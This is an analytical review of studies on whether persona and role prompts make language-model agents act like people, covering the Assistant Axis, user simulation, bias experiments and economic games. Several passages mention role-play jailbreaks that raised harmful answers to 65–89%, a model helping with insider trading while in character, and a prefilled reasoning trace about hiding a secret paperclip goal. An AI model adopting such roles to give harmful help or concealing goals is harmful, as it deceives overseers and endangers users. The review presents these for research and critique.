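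Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Researchers have identified patterns of activity that appear when a person in a text is being sarcastic or secretive. When they induce these patterns while the model answers as the Assistant, the Assistant behaves the same way. Patterns associated with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also common when the model answers as the Assistant, so the character does not draw only on people. Marks and colleagues warn that the patterns a model keeps from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does.

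### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such characters inside three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They paired each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character.

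As a model generates text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that did not express the role and averaged the middle layer's activations over the rest. This gave them a "role vector", a single list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state while it plays the role. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

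They then calculated the directions along which these vectors differ most. Along the main direction, characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan are at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant are at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues also recorded the models without a role. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, this default Assistant was only 0.03 from the consultant's end. In the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the closer end.

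The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average of the fully in-character role vectors

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they added multiples of it to the model's activations while it generated text, a method called steering. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models usually accepted these roles while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A model prompted to be a debugger and steered the same way claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

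Qwen mostly described invented human lives, Gemma more often took on a non-human identity, and Llama did each about equally often. When pushed harder away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma both switched to a mystical, theatrical style, so the opposite of the Assistant is not an ordinary person.

Role prompts also changed models' behavior as well as their self-descriptions. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks that tried to get harmful help from models by assigning them a character willing to give it. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. Steering them toward the Assistant reduced the rate considerably. An ordinary biography may have a much smaller effect, since these prompts were designed to break a model's restrictions.

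The axis is partly present before a model is trained as a chatbot. Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, applied it to the base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant made the models speak more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. This supports the claim by Marks and colleagues that the Assistant draws on helpful human characters, at least for these two model families.

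A model can also drift away from the Assistant persona without a role prompt. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing tasks but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI systems have an inner life. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. This suggests that a model's position depends more on the current request than on its previous position.

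In one case study, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the Assistant, and requests for practical explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The same might happen in a simulation of the lake. The model would be further into the role of John when the fishermen chat about their families, and closer to the Assistant when the harness prompts it for a catch in tons. If so, lively conversations between fishermen would not be evidence that the model was also in character when it chose the catch. Lu and colleagues did not study simulations with several agents, and none of their three models was a frontier system or trained for extended reasoning.

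The study shows that role prompts change a model's internal state and, through it, some of its behaviour. It gives no evidence that the resulting behaviour is human-like, because Lu and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers, so a model's position on the axis doesn't determine its character. The role vectors also average only answers that a judge recognised as expressing the role, so they would exclude an untypical answer even if a real consultant had given it.

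### An assistant playing a person

Kang's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), argues that a chat model told to act as a person produces the Assistant's idea of how that person ought to behave. This is a less favourable view than comparing the model to an author, for whom a persona prompt would simply mean writing another character. Kang recommends simulating people with base models instead, and calls them "human–language mixture models" because they learn from the writing of a huge number of different people. If Kang is right, many reported failures of simulated people result from using an assistant for the job. The later paper by Kang and colleagues makes the same argument, but uses the name "persona mixture models".

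Kang tested seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version. The models had to write the next human message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. One measure was surprisal, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. The table shows the average surprisal per token for two of the pairs on Reddit.

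| Model | Surprisal of its own text | Surprisal of human text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained for reasoning | 1.19 | 4.45 |

Post-training lowered the typical probability Qwen gave to a token in a human message from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 86, and made the model's own text highly predictable. Kang argues that a faithful simulator should give its own text and human text similar surprisal. By that test, the post-trained Mistral does better than its base version, with a surprisal gap of 0.25 against 0.47, and the base version's own text is less predictable than human text. Both base models predicted the human messages more accurately than their post-trained versions, which is a better argument for base models and agrees with the finding by Binz and colleagues on psychological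 experiments.

In one travel-planning task, the simulated user has a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating because of COVID, and the assistant opens by asking how the user is doing. The human participant said they were alright, and the base model answered similarly, but the chat model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. An agent that treats its description as a list of points to mention would probably overplay a biography too. For example, a fisherman whose persona mentions a love of nature might bring it up every month.

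The two kinds of model received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Base models received only the conversation, while chat models were also told that they were simulating a user. The chat models usually received the person's earlier messages but never a detailed life story, and adding one might have narrowed the gap. The results were not uniform either. In a test of how requests, answers and other conversational moves follow one another, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 14B was slightly closer to people than its base model.

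Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes go off topic and lose track of a person's intentions in long conversations. They propose a "tandem model", in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a chat model selects one without changing it. The tandem model's sequences of conversational moves were the closest to people's, and it kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

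Most of this evidence concerns what people write, but a simulation of the lake has to reproduce what they do. Kang and colleagues warn that training texts contain many intentions that nobody carried out, so they recommend asking a simulated person what he has just done instead of what he will do. Kang has also applied the method to economic games, and reports that base models given long life stories reproduced people's favouritism toward their own political party.

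Both accounts can be partly right. A prompt can make a chat model behave very differently from the Assistant, as the jailbreaks show, but some role prompts barely change its behavior, as with the economist from Alibaba. One way to tell whether the Assistant is still present is to give a model very different characters and look for habits they all share. The politeness that Mei and Isabella shared in Smallville looks like one such habit.

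### No prompt is neutral

A chat model with no persona in its prompt still plays a character, the Assistant, which has its own manners and values. Lu and colleagues recorded the default Assistant both with no system prompt and with instructions such as "Respond as yourself", and treated the results as the same character. An experiment that uses a prompt without a persona as its control therefore compares the persona with the Assistant, and cannot show how the model would act without a character.

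The shift toward humans depends on the starting point as well as the persona. In the invented dictator game, people give 28%, and a model gives 50% as the Assistant but 40% as John, which is 10 points closer to people. Suppose a second model also gives 40% as John, but 35% as the Assistant. The same persona then moves it 5 points further from people. If a study reported only the shift, the persona would look like a success in the first model and a failure in the second, even though both give the same amount as John. Studies should therefore also report how far each prompt's results are from the human data.

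Even a prompt for a base model suggests a speaker, because the researcher has to present the game as some kind of text, and a forum post, an interview and an economics exercise each suggest a different one. A speaker left unspecified is not representative of people in general, because some groups write much more of the text on the web than others. Telling a chat model that it is an AI system is not neutral either, since its training text also contains many AI characters.

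### Real people, stereotypes and stories

Once a persona has moved a model away from the Assistant, the new behaviour can resemble several things, including real people and stereotypes of them. The fisherman prompt may make the model behave more like real fishermen, whose interviews and forum posts are part of what it learned from, or more like what people who have never worked on a boat imagine fishermen to be. Kang similarly distinguishes answering as a member of a group would from imitating what outsiders believe about the group.

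The third possibility is that the model treats the prompt as fiction, where characters do what the plot requires. In an example from Marks and colleagues, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock motive in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. A prompt about five friends and a lake that could run out of fish also resembles the start of a story. A model might empty the lake because greed leads to ruin in such stories, or save it because one wise fisherman persuades the others.

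A researcher needs different data to detect each of these. Suppose the agents take 10 tons on average. If real fishermen take 14 tons in the same task, and outsiders guess that they would take 10, the agents are closer to the stereotype than to real fishermen. If all three figures are 10, the stereotype is accurate and the researcher cannot use the averages to tell the two explanations apart, although the agents may still vary less than real fishermen. To test for the influence of fiction, the researcher can keep the role and the payoffs and change only the signs of a plot, such as a warning that the lake is in danger, which can be removed when the agents can already see the size of the stock. If the catch changes, the agents were responding to the story as well as to the role.

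## Do role prompts make single agents act more like people?

Several studies compare agents with people who did the same task. Each agent decides alone or plays one other player, so group effects don't complicate the result.

The role prompts in these studies combine up to three elements: a bare label saying that the model is a human or a study participant; demographic details, such as age, sex and education; and a stated trait or bias, such as selfishness. These elements need to be tested separately because an agent told that it is selfish has practically been told how to play the game, whereas an agent told only that it is human still has to work out how to behave.

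### From study participant to biased human

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, measured it in 1,100 people and then in agents that stood in for them. Each person talked to a chatbot that ended by offering a choice between two road-safety budgets, two investments or two college jobs. Depending on the version, the current arrangement was one option, the other or neither. For example, 86% of people chose an even budget split when it was existing policy, but about half did when the existing policy was a 60/40 split. Before the choice, some people answered easy questions about topics such as music, while others did arithmetic and memorised details. The harder tasks did not significantly change their bias.

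Each agent received one participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. The opening instruction had three levels. At Level 1, it read "You are a participant in a research study". At Level 2, it described the participant as human and the agent was told to answer as naturally as in everyday life. At Level 3, the agent was told to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", including status quo bias, and to make intuitive and sometimes irrational judgements.

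The measure of bias is Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share who choose an option when it is the status quo, and p₂ is the share who choose it when the other option is the status quo. If the status quo makes no difference, h is 0. If everyone always chooses the status quo, h is 3.14. The change from about half to 86% gives an h of roughly 0.8. The table shows the results for people and for GPT-4.1.

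| Choice and preceding conversation | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, easy | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Budget, hard | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Investment, easy | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Investment, hard | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.76 |
| College job, easy | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| College job, hard | 0.58 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.63 |

Averaged over the six rows, the distance between the agents and people is 0.91 at level 1, 0.84 at level 2 and 2.20 at level 3. Calling the participant human and asking for natural answers (level 2) made little difference overall, bringing the agents 0.07 closer to people than at level 1. Ordering the agents to be biased (level 3) moved them 1.29 further away than at level 1.

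At level 3, GPT-4.1's bias was close to the maximum in nearly every case. If the prompt had made it more human-like, the bias would have been strongest for the budget, weaker for the jobs and absent for the investments, so level 3 mainly measures obedience. Pilli and Nallur also describe the bias at this level as forced. A further test would be to order agents to prefer change for its own sake, a preference people in this experiment did not show. If the agents complied just as strongly, obedience would explain the result.

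Level 3 agents came closest to people on one measure, the change in bias between easy and hard conversations. People's bias barely changed, and the agents' bias barely changed in two of the three choices. But these agents almost always follow the status quo, so they have little room to become more biased, and the similarity is weak evidence of how they respond to mental effort.

The paper's main claim is that levels 1 and 2 reproduced human biases with perfect precision. Precision is the share of the agents' significant biases that people also showed. It ignores the size of a bias, so GPT-4.1's effect in the job choice counts as a success even though it was about five to six times the human one at both levels. The result also depends on the model. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini had the same perfect precision at these levels, but GPT-5 scored 0 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 2.

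The published table of people's choices does not match the reported effect sizes. It shows 78% of people choosing the high-risk investment when it was the status quo and 26% when it was not, which would be a very large bias. Swapping the two options in one status quo condition of each scenario makes the table match all six human effect sizes. The error is more likely to be in the table than in the effect sizes, because if the table were correct, the effect size calculation would give a score near zero to agents that always kept the status quo, but the agents ordered to favour it scored near the maximum. The human result for the investments still needs confirmation, because it is part of the evidence for obedience.

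Pilli and Nallur also showed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini only the choice, with no demographics, conversation or mention of a participant. Both models still showed status quo bias. Precision was 0.80 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for GPT-4.1 mini, and rose to 1.0 for both when the arithmetic questions came first. The role-play framing therefore did not create the bias, although it may have affected its size.

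In another test, the researchers replaced the participants' answers in the conversations with random text. This only slightly lowered the models' precision in predicting individual decisions, which for GPT-4.1 had been at most 0.69 with the real answers. The agents seem to have relied on the scenario and the chatbot's questions, and hardly at all on what the person they represented had said.

### A student who earns course credit

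A persona should have its best chance of helping when it accurately describes the people in the comparison. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game that 175 people had already played. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then shows whether the potion worked. Players earn nothing extra for learning a recipe, so their choice of potion shows which goals they set without a reward. After the rounds, players take a surprise test on the recipes. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in rotation.

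The persona begins "You are a university student participating in a psychology study" and adds that the student is earning course credit. It asks the model to answer honestly and naturally, as a typical participant would. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times with this text and 50 times without it. The control prompt described the same game and listed all previous rounds. The table gives average results for two of the models.

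| Measure | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as student | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as in the previous round | 54% | 93% | 95% | 53% | 33% |
| Correct recipes while learning | 40% | 87% | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 22% | 23% | 99% | 98% |
| Full rotations through all six potions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Guesses that tried ingredients in listed order | 13.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

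GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and brewed the same potion for the rest of the game, which explains its high success rate while learning and its poor test result. The student persona changed almost nothing, and Qwen3 32B also kept a similar habit when given the persona.

Gemini's behaviour did change with the persona, mostly becoming less like people's. How often it repeated a potion or rotated through all six differed significantly from people's behaviour only when it had the persona. The gap in repetition grew by 20 percentage points. People do rotate through the potions, but Gemini as a student did so five times as often.

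The persona also made Gemini's runs more varied. The standard deviation in the number of rotations rose from 2.3 to 7.5, again overshooting the human figure, which was 2.4. The persona did help on one measure, since Gemini's preferences for potions at particular positions in the list no longer differed significantly from people's.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but a lack of deliberation does not seem to explain its fixation on one potion. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, without the persona, it repeated potions even more often (98%). The same request reduced Gemini's repetition to 30% and raised its rotations to 4.4, which resembles the effect of the persona. The student prompt may therefore have made Gemini more methodical rather than more like a student. Testing this would require comparing the persona with a plain instruction to be thorough, which nobody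 has done.

### Agents with a full set of demographics

Many simulations use more detailed identities than "a university student". In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), Ma had ten models play the dictator game 10,000 times each, with a new identity every time. A program randomly chose nine demographic details, such as age, sex, education, race and occupation. It added one of 16 Myers-Briggs types, which classify personality along four either-or dimensions, such as introversion or extraversion. It also varied the sum of money, whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

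Most models mainly gave either nothing or half. In the human experiments that Ma uses for comparison, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, with the rest spread in between. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous spread but still differed from people. Assigning thousands of different identities did not produce the variety of a human sample.

Ma then tested whether each detail changed giving in the same direction as it does among people. Human studies have found a consistent direction for 12 of the details. For example, women generally give more than men, and people give more to friends than to strangers. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, matched the human direction on 10 of the 12, Qwen2.5 72B on nine, GPT-4o on two and the smallest Phi-3 model on none. Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Introverted personas gave less than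 extraverted ones in the smallest and largest Llama models, as Ma expected from human research, but more in the 70B model.

In a second version, the models predicted what a person with the given identity would do, instead of playing that person. The results were similar, with the 405B and 70B Llama models each matching 10 factors and GPT-4o matching four. The weak results therefore do not come only from asking a model to play a person.

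Ma concludes that a human-like identity alone does not produce human-like behaviour. The experiment supports this insofar as agents with full human identities still differed from people. But the study had no control prompt without an identity, so it cannot show whether the identities moved the models closer to people or further away. The results for the smallest models are also weak. Ma kept only answers with correct sums, which made up 96% of the trials for Llama 70B but 5% for the smallest Qwen model. With only 535 usable games, many real effects of a persona would not reach significance.

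### Human-like play without a role

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, found that models can behave like people without being given a role, rather than staying at the Assistant's defaults or choosing whatever earns the most points. They used an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played one-round games against random opponents. Both players earned 10 points if they cooperated and 5 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned between 5 and 15 points and the cooperator between 0 and 10, depending on the game. The combinations make 121 games, including the prisoner's dilemma and games in which cooperating is always the better choice.

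Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open models play these games without a persona. People cooperated in 48% of decisions, Llama in 40%, Qwen in 57% and Mistral in 72%. Llama and Qwen were about equally close to the human average, but they differed in when they cooperated. Across the 121 games, Llama's pattern closely resembled the human one, including people's departures from payoff-aligned play, while Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. Mistral cooperated mainly when mutual cooperation paid at least as much as exploiting the other player. About a fifth of the human players followed a similar rule.

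Llama's human-like pattern depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked directly for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The pattern began to emerge when they led the model through a series of reasoning steps, and became clear after Qwen removed answers with faulty logic. None of these steps told Llama to be human, but they were a strong intervention, and the human data helped to show which method worked. The study therefore shows that a persona is unnecessary for human-like play in these games, but not that Llama plays this way by default.

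This result also makes persona experiments harder to interpret. If asking for reasoning can turn nearly random choices into a human-like pattern, a persona that makes a model reason more could appear to make it more human. Experiments therefore need to use the same reasoning instruction and the same method of extracting answers with and without the persona.

Molinaro and colleagues also found human-like behaviour without personas in a fishing game. A player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish, and loses the contents by switching to a different animal. People tend to stay with their first choice after switching has become the better option. On a scale where 0 is optimal and positive values mean staying too long, people averaged 3.2, compared with 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.7 for Qwen3 32B. Neither model differed significantly from people. GPT-5 stayed even longer, at 4.6. Centaur, a model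 trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, switched too early, at −1.7.

Qwen matched the human bias, but its similarity to people is limited. When it switched, it was worse than people at choosing the best alternative, so it filled 34 nets on average, compared with 39 for people. Gemini was close to people on all three measures, but the human data were public, so Molinaro and colleagues cannot rule out that Gemini had seen them in training.

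The choice of model can matter more than whether it is given a role, but a model's family doesn't reliably predict how closely it will resemble people. A small Qwen2.5 model stayed near the equilibrium in the cooperation games, while the larger Qwen3 matched a human bias in the fishing game. Gemini resembled people in several respects until it received a persona.

### Selfish, unselfish and fair players

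Traits stated in the prompt have much stronger effects. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, the study of three older chatbots in trust games, also told the models to act as selfish or unselfish players. These personas explained more of the variation in behaviour than the choice of chatbot or the version of the game. As selfish players, all three chatbots trusted less and returned less than people did. As an unselfish player, ChatGPT-4 trusted more and returned more than people did. Average human behaviour lay between the two personas.

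A mixture of such personas can match human data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an early experiment by the economist John Horton, in which a GPT-3 model without a persona always chose the option with the highest total payoff for both players. When Horton told it to care about its own payoff, the total or fairness, it followed each instruction precisely. The simulated population reproduced human choices when 52% of it was selfish, 32% was concerned with the total and 15% was concerned with fairness. Because those shares came from the human data, the match only shows that the researcher chose the right mixture. Such a population is useful for prediction if it also matches people's choices in new games.

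A trait can also affect what an agent says more than what it does. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked models how characters would behave in a trust game, then had the models play those characters. The models' stated beliefs were systematically inconsistent with their later behaviour, both for individual characters and for whole groups, even when the beliefs were plausible. An interview in which John says he trusts his neighbours is therefore weak evidence that his agent will send them money.

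Agents' explanations for their choices have a similar weakness. Ma tested whether agents gave more when their explanations contained more words that psychologists associate with compassion or empathy. They did in 31 of 80 comparisons for compassion and 21 of 100 for empathy. In the rest, the words had no significant relation to giving or went with giving less. The word categories come from research on Facebook posts and may not suit short explanations of a game, but the result is a reason not to treat a compassionate explanation as a measure of generosity.

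### Label, demographics or traits?

The table below uses Ma's results to compare the effects of demographic details, personality and the situation in the game. Each group contains four factors, which gives 40 comparisons per group across the ten models. A match means the factor had a significant effect in the same direction as in human studies.

| Part of the prompt | Factors | Matches with human studies |
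|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, education, sex, marriage | 11 of 40 |
| Personality type | Four Myers-Briggs dimensions | 21 of 40 |
| Situation | Friend, later meeting, option to take, amount of money | 26 of 40 |

The sizes of the effects follow the same order. In Ma's charts, making the agent female changed giving by at most a few percentage points of the available sum. A "feeling" personality raised it by up to about 10 points in some models, and the option to take money lowered it by as much as half the sum. A Myers-Briggs type describes a trait without mentioning the game, so it leaves the model more to work out than an instruction to be selfish would. Even so, the agents responded more reliably to the situation than to their assigned personas.

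Demographic detail thus has a small effect, and usually not the one we would expect from human studies. It may still be useful when demographic differences are large and well documented in the training data, as they are for some political opinions. But a researcher who gives half of the agents female names cannot expect them to reproduce the difference in generosity between men and women.

There is less evidence on the label alone, because no study here adds only the word "human". The closest comparison is between the first two levels in Pilli and Nallur, where the label came with a request for natural answers. The two together brought GPT-4.1 only 0.07 closer to people, on a scale that runs to 3.14. The student persona had almost no effect on two models and moved the third away from people on the measures that changed most. These results suggest that the label's effect is weak and unreliable,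 at least in models up to GPT-5, the newest in these persona tests.

Stated traits and biases change behaviour the most, but often push it past the human level. An agent told to be biased or selfish tends to act that way everywhere, whereas people are selfish in some situations and generous in others. This resembles Kang's finding that chat models treat a persona as a list of points to express. Researchers can correct for this exaggeration by weakening the instruction or mixing different personas until the results fit human data. They then need human data from a different task to test whether the agents have become more like people in general.

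The fisherman prompt in GovSim contains a label and an occupation but no stated trait, so these results give little reason to expect that the name John makes a model fish like a person. They do not rule it out, because none of these experiments gave a model an occupation and then tested it on a task from that occupation. A complete test would use eight prompts to cover every combination of label, occupation and trait, keep the model and the method of obtaining answers the same, and compare the results with data from real fishermen playing the same game.

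## Do assigned roles override the incentives of a game?

The fisherman prompt in GovSim contains both a role and a reward of a thousand dollars per ton. If the two favour different catches, the agent's choice shows which has more influence. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether roles or rewards have more influence in a game about environmental policy. They concluded that agents with personas act out their roles even when they can see that another action has a higher payoff. Their data partly support this conclusion but also include evidence against it.

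### Four roles and sixteen outcomes

The game has four players, who each choose once between two actions without seeing the others' choices.

| Player | Green action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Produce cleanly | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Do not regulate |
| Environmental activist | Campaign | Do not campaign |
| Citizen | Support green products | Buy cheap products |

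Four players each choose one of two actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes. The outcome is called the "green transition" if all four choose the green action and the "tragedy of the commons" if all four choose the other action.

With help from GPT-5, the researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with a short story and a table of payoffs for all 16 outcomes. In 41 green scenarios, the green transition is a Nash equilibrium and the tragedy is not. One introduces a carbon tax of $200 per ton, which costs polluting factories more than they earn. In the other 12, the tragedy scenarios, the reverse is true. In one, a trade embargo blocks the parts that clean factories need, and polluting becomes seven times as profitable as usual.

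The experiment varied whether the prompt gave agents a persona and whether it showed them the payoff table or left them to infer the incentives from the story. The industrialist's persona describes the head of a manufacturing conglomerate "balancing profits and public scrutiny", who prefers profit but knows that repeated scandals could lead to harsh regulation. The prompt without a persona describes the agent as a player in a strategic game who should choose based on the payoff information.

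Manoranjan and Gaikwad used four open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each run, one model played all four roles. They ran every scenario five times, for a total of 205 green runs and 60 tragedy runs per model for each combination of persona and payoff visibility.

### How to check for an equilibrium

A researcher can check whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would get by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. The payoffs below are invented.

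| Player | Payoff in the tragedy | After switching alone | Payoff in the green transition | After switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Government | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Activist | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Citizen | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The tragedy is an equilibrium because every player would lose by switching alone. The green transition is better for all four players, but it is not an equilibrium because the industrialist could raise his payoff from 8 to 11 by polluting.

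If the industrialist produces cleanly while the others stay with their tragedy actions, he earns 2 instead of 7. This choice is not payoff-aligned, but the reason could be his persona, the model's general preference for protecting the environment, or a mistake in reading the table. In a published scenario about a debt crisis, the industrialist earns more by polluting whatever the others do, because the lowest payoff for polluting is 9.5 and the highest for clean production is 3.0.

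The rate at which groups reach an equilibrium can be low even when most agents follow the incentives, because all four agents in a group must choose the right action. If each does so independently 80% of the time, the group reaches an equilibrium in 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs. When the tragedy is the only equilibrium, a single activist who always campaigns reduces the rate to zero, even if the other three follow their payoffs perfectly.

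### Equilibrium with and without personas

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an equilibrium.

| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy, Llama 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragedy, Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragedy, Qwen 7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Tragedy, Qwen 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
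| Green, Llama 8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green, Mistral 7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Green, Qwen 7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green, Qwen 32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |

In the tragedy scenarios, groups with personas almost never reached an equilibrium, whether or not they saw the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. When the payoffs were visible, only the Qwen models reached an equilibrium more often without personas.

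Combining visible payoffs with no personas had the opposite effect in the green scenarios. Without personas, Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when the payoffs were hidden but in 16.6% when they were visible. With personas and visible payoffs, it reached one in 74.6% of runs. Llama stayed above 93% throughout.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret this as a switch from following roles to following payoffs. But agents that follow payoffs should do well in both kinds of scenario, and Qwen 32B did so only in the tragedy scenarios. Its results are closer to those of an agent that always chose the selfish-sounding action without reading the table, which would score 100% in the tragedy scenarios and 0% in the green ones. The words "strategic game" may also suggest a character, a ruthless and selfish player. Alternatively, some green scenarios may have several equilibria, and the agents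 may have aimed for different ones.

The published counts conflict, so they cannot settle the question. The appendix tables that classify each run's outcome list no tragedies, even among the 54 runs in which Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios. Another table gives 93 tragedies for the two Qwen models together, without personas and with visible payoffs, but it counts every equilibrium in a tragedy scenario as the tragedy. Either the program that classified the outcomes missed the tragedies, or the agents reached some other equilibrium. Under the same conditions, the counts for the green scenarios also imply more green transitions than equilibria for Mistral (133 against 103) and Qwen 7B (132 against 108), which should be impossible because the green transition is always an equilibrium in those scenarios.

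Another reported result is that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green transitions. No scenario made both the green transition and the tragedy an equilibrium, so this figure doesn't show that the agents preferred one equilibrium to the other. It mostly repeats the finding that groups with personas reached equilibria in green scenarios and hardly ever in tragedy scenarios.

### The payoffs still mattered

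The share of tragedy runs in which all four agents chose the green action gives a better picture of what the personas did.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown, with or without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 45.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.7% | 15.0% | 0% |

When the payoffs were hidden, the persona prompt raised the share of green transitions by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though the stories made the incentives fairly clear. The embargo story states outright that polluting is the only economically viable option.

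Once the agents saw the payoffs, no group in any of the four models reached the green transition, with or without personas, so at least one agent in every group chose the other action. These counts come from the same appendix and need the same caution, but if they are correct, agents with personas did respond to incentives. For example, Qwen 7B, playing an industrialist with a persona, cited the payoffs of 15.0 and 14.0 in the table and then chose to pollute. If the activist in the same group still campaigned, the outcome would be neither a green transition nor the tragedy. Separate results for each role would show how often this happened.

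The counts also show that Llama responded to the payoffs, even though its four agents never reached an equilibrium together in the tragedy scenarios. With personas, its share of green transitions fell from 45% to zero when the payoff table became visible.

### Was it the persona?

Besides an identity, each persona includes a hint about future consequences. The government's includes a warning that inaction risks future crises, and the citizen's includes a statement that green products lead to cleaner communities in the long term. The game lasts one round, so none of this can happen within it, but the hints still give the agents a reason to choose the green action. The prompt without a persona adds an instruction to use the payoff information. It is therefore not a true control, because the two prompts differ in identity, hints about consequences and instructions.

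Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tested seven wordings of the personas, and describe six of them: the original and five variants.

- One gives the same description in more detail.
- One reduces it to a bare label, such as "You are the [role] agent in this game".
- One turns the players into stereotypes, including an executive who sees regulation as a threat and a citizen who doubts that green products are worth the extra cost.
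- One keeps the descriptions but changes the labels, so that the industrialist becomes a business leader.
- One keeps the original personas but tells the agents to maximise their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style.

Across these wordings, the average scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 different kinds of outcome, depending on the model, and some scenarios produced as many as five. This suggests that the results depend on how a persona is worded. But a single wording can also produce different outcomes across repeated runs, so these counts need to be compared with counts from repeated runs of the same prompt.

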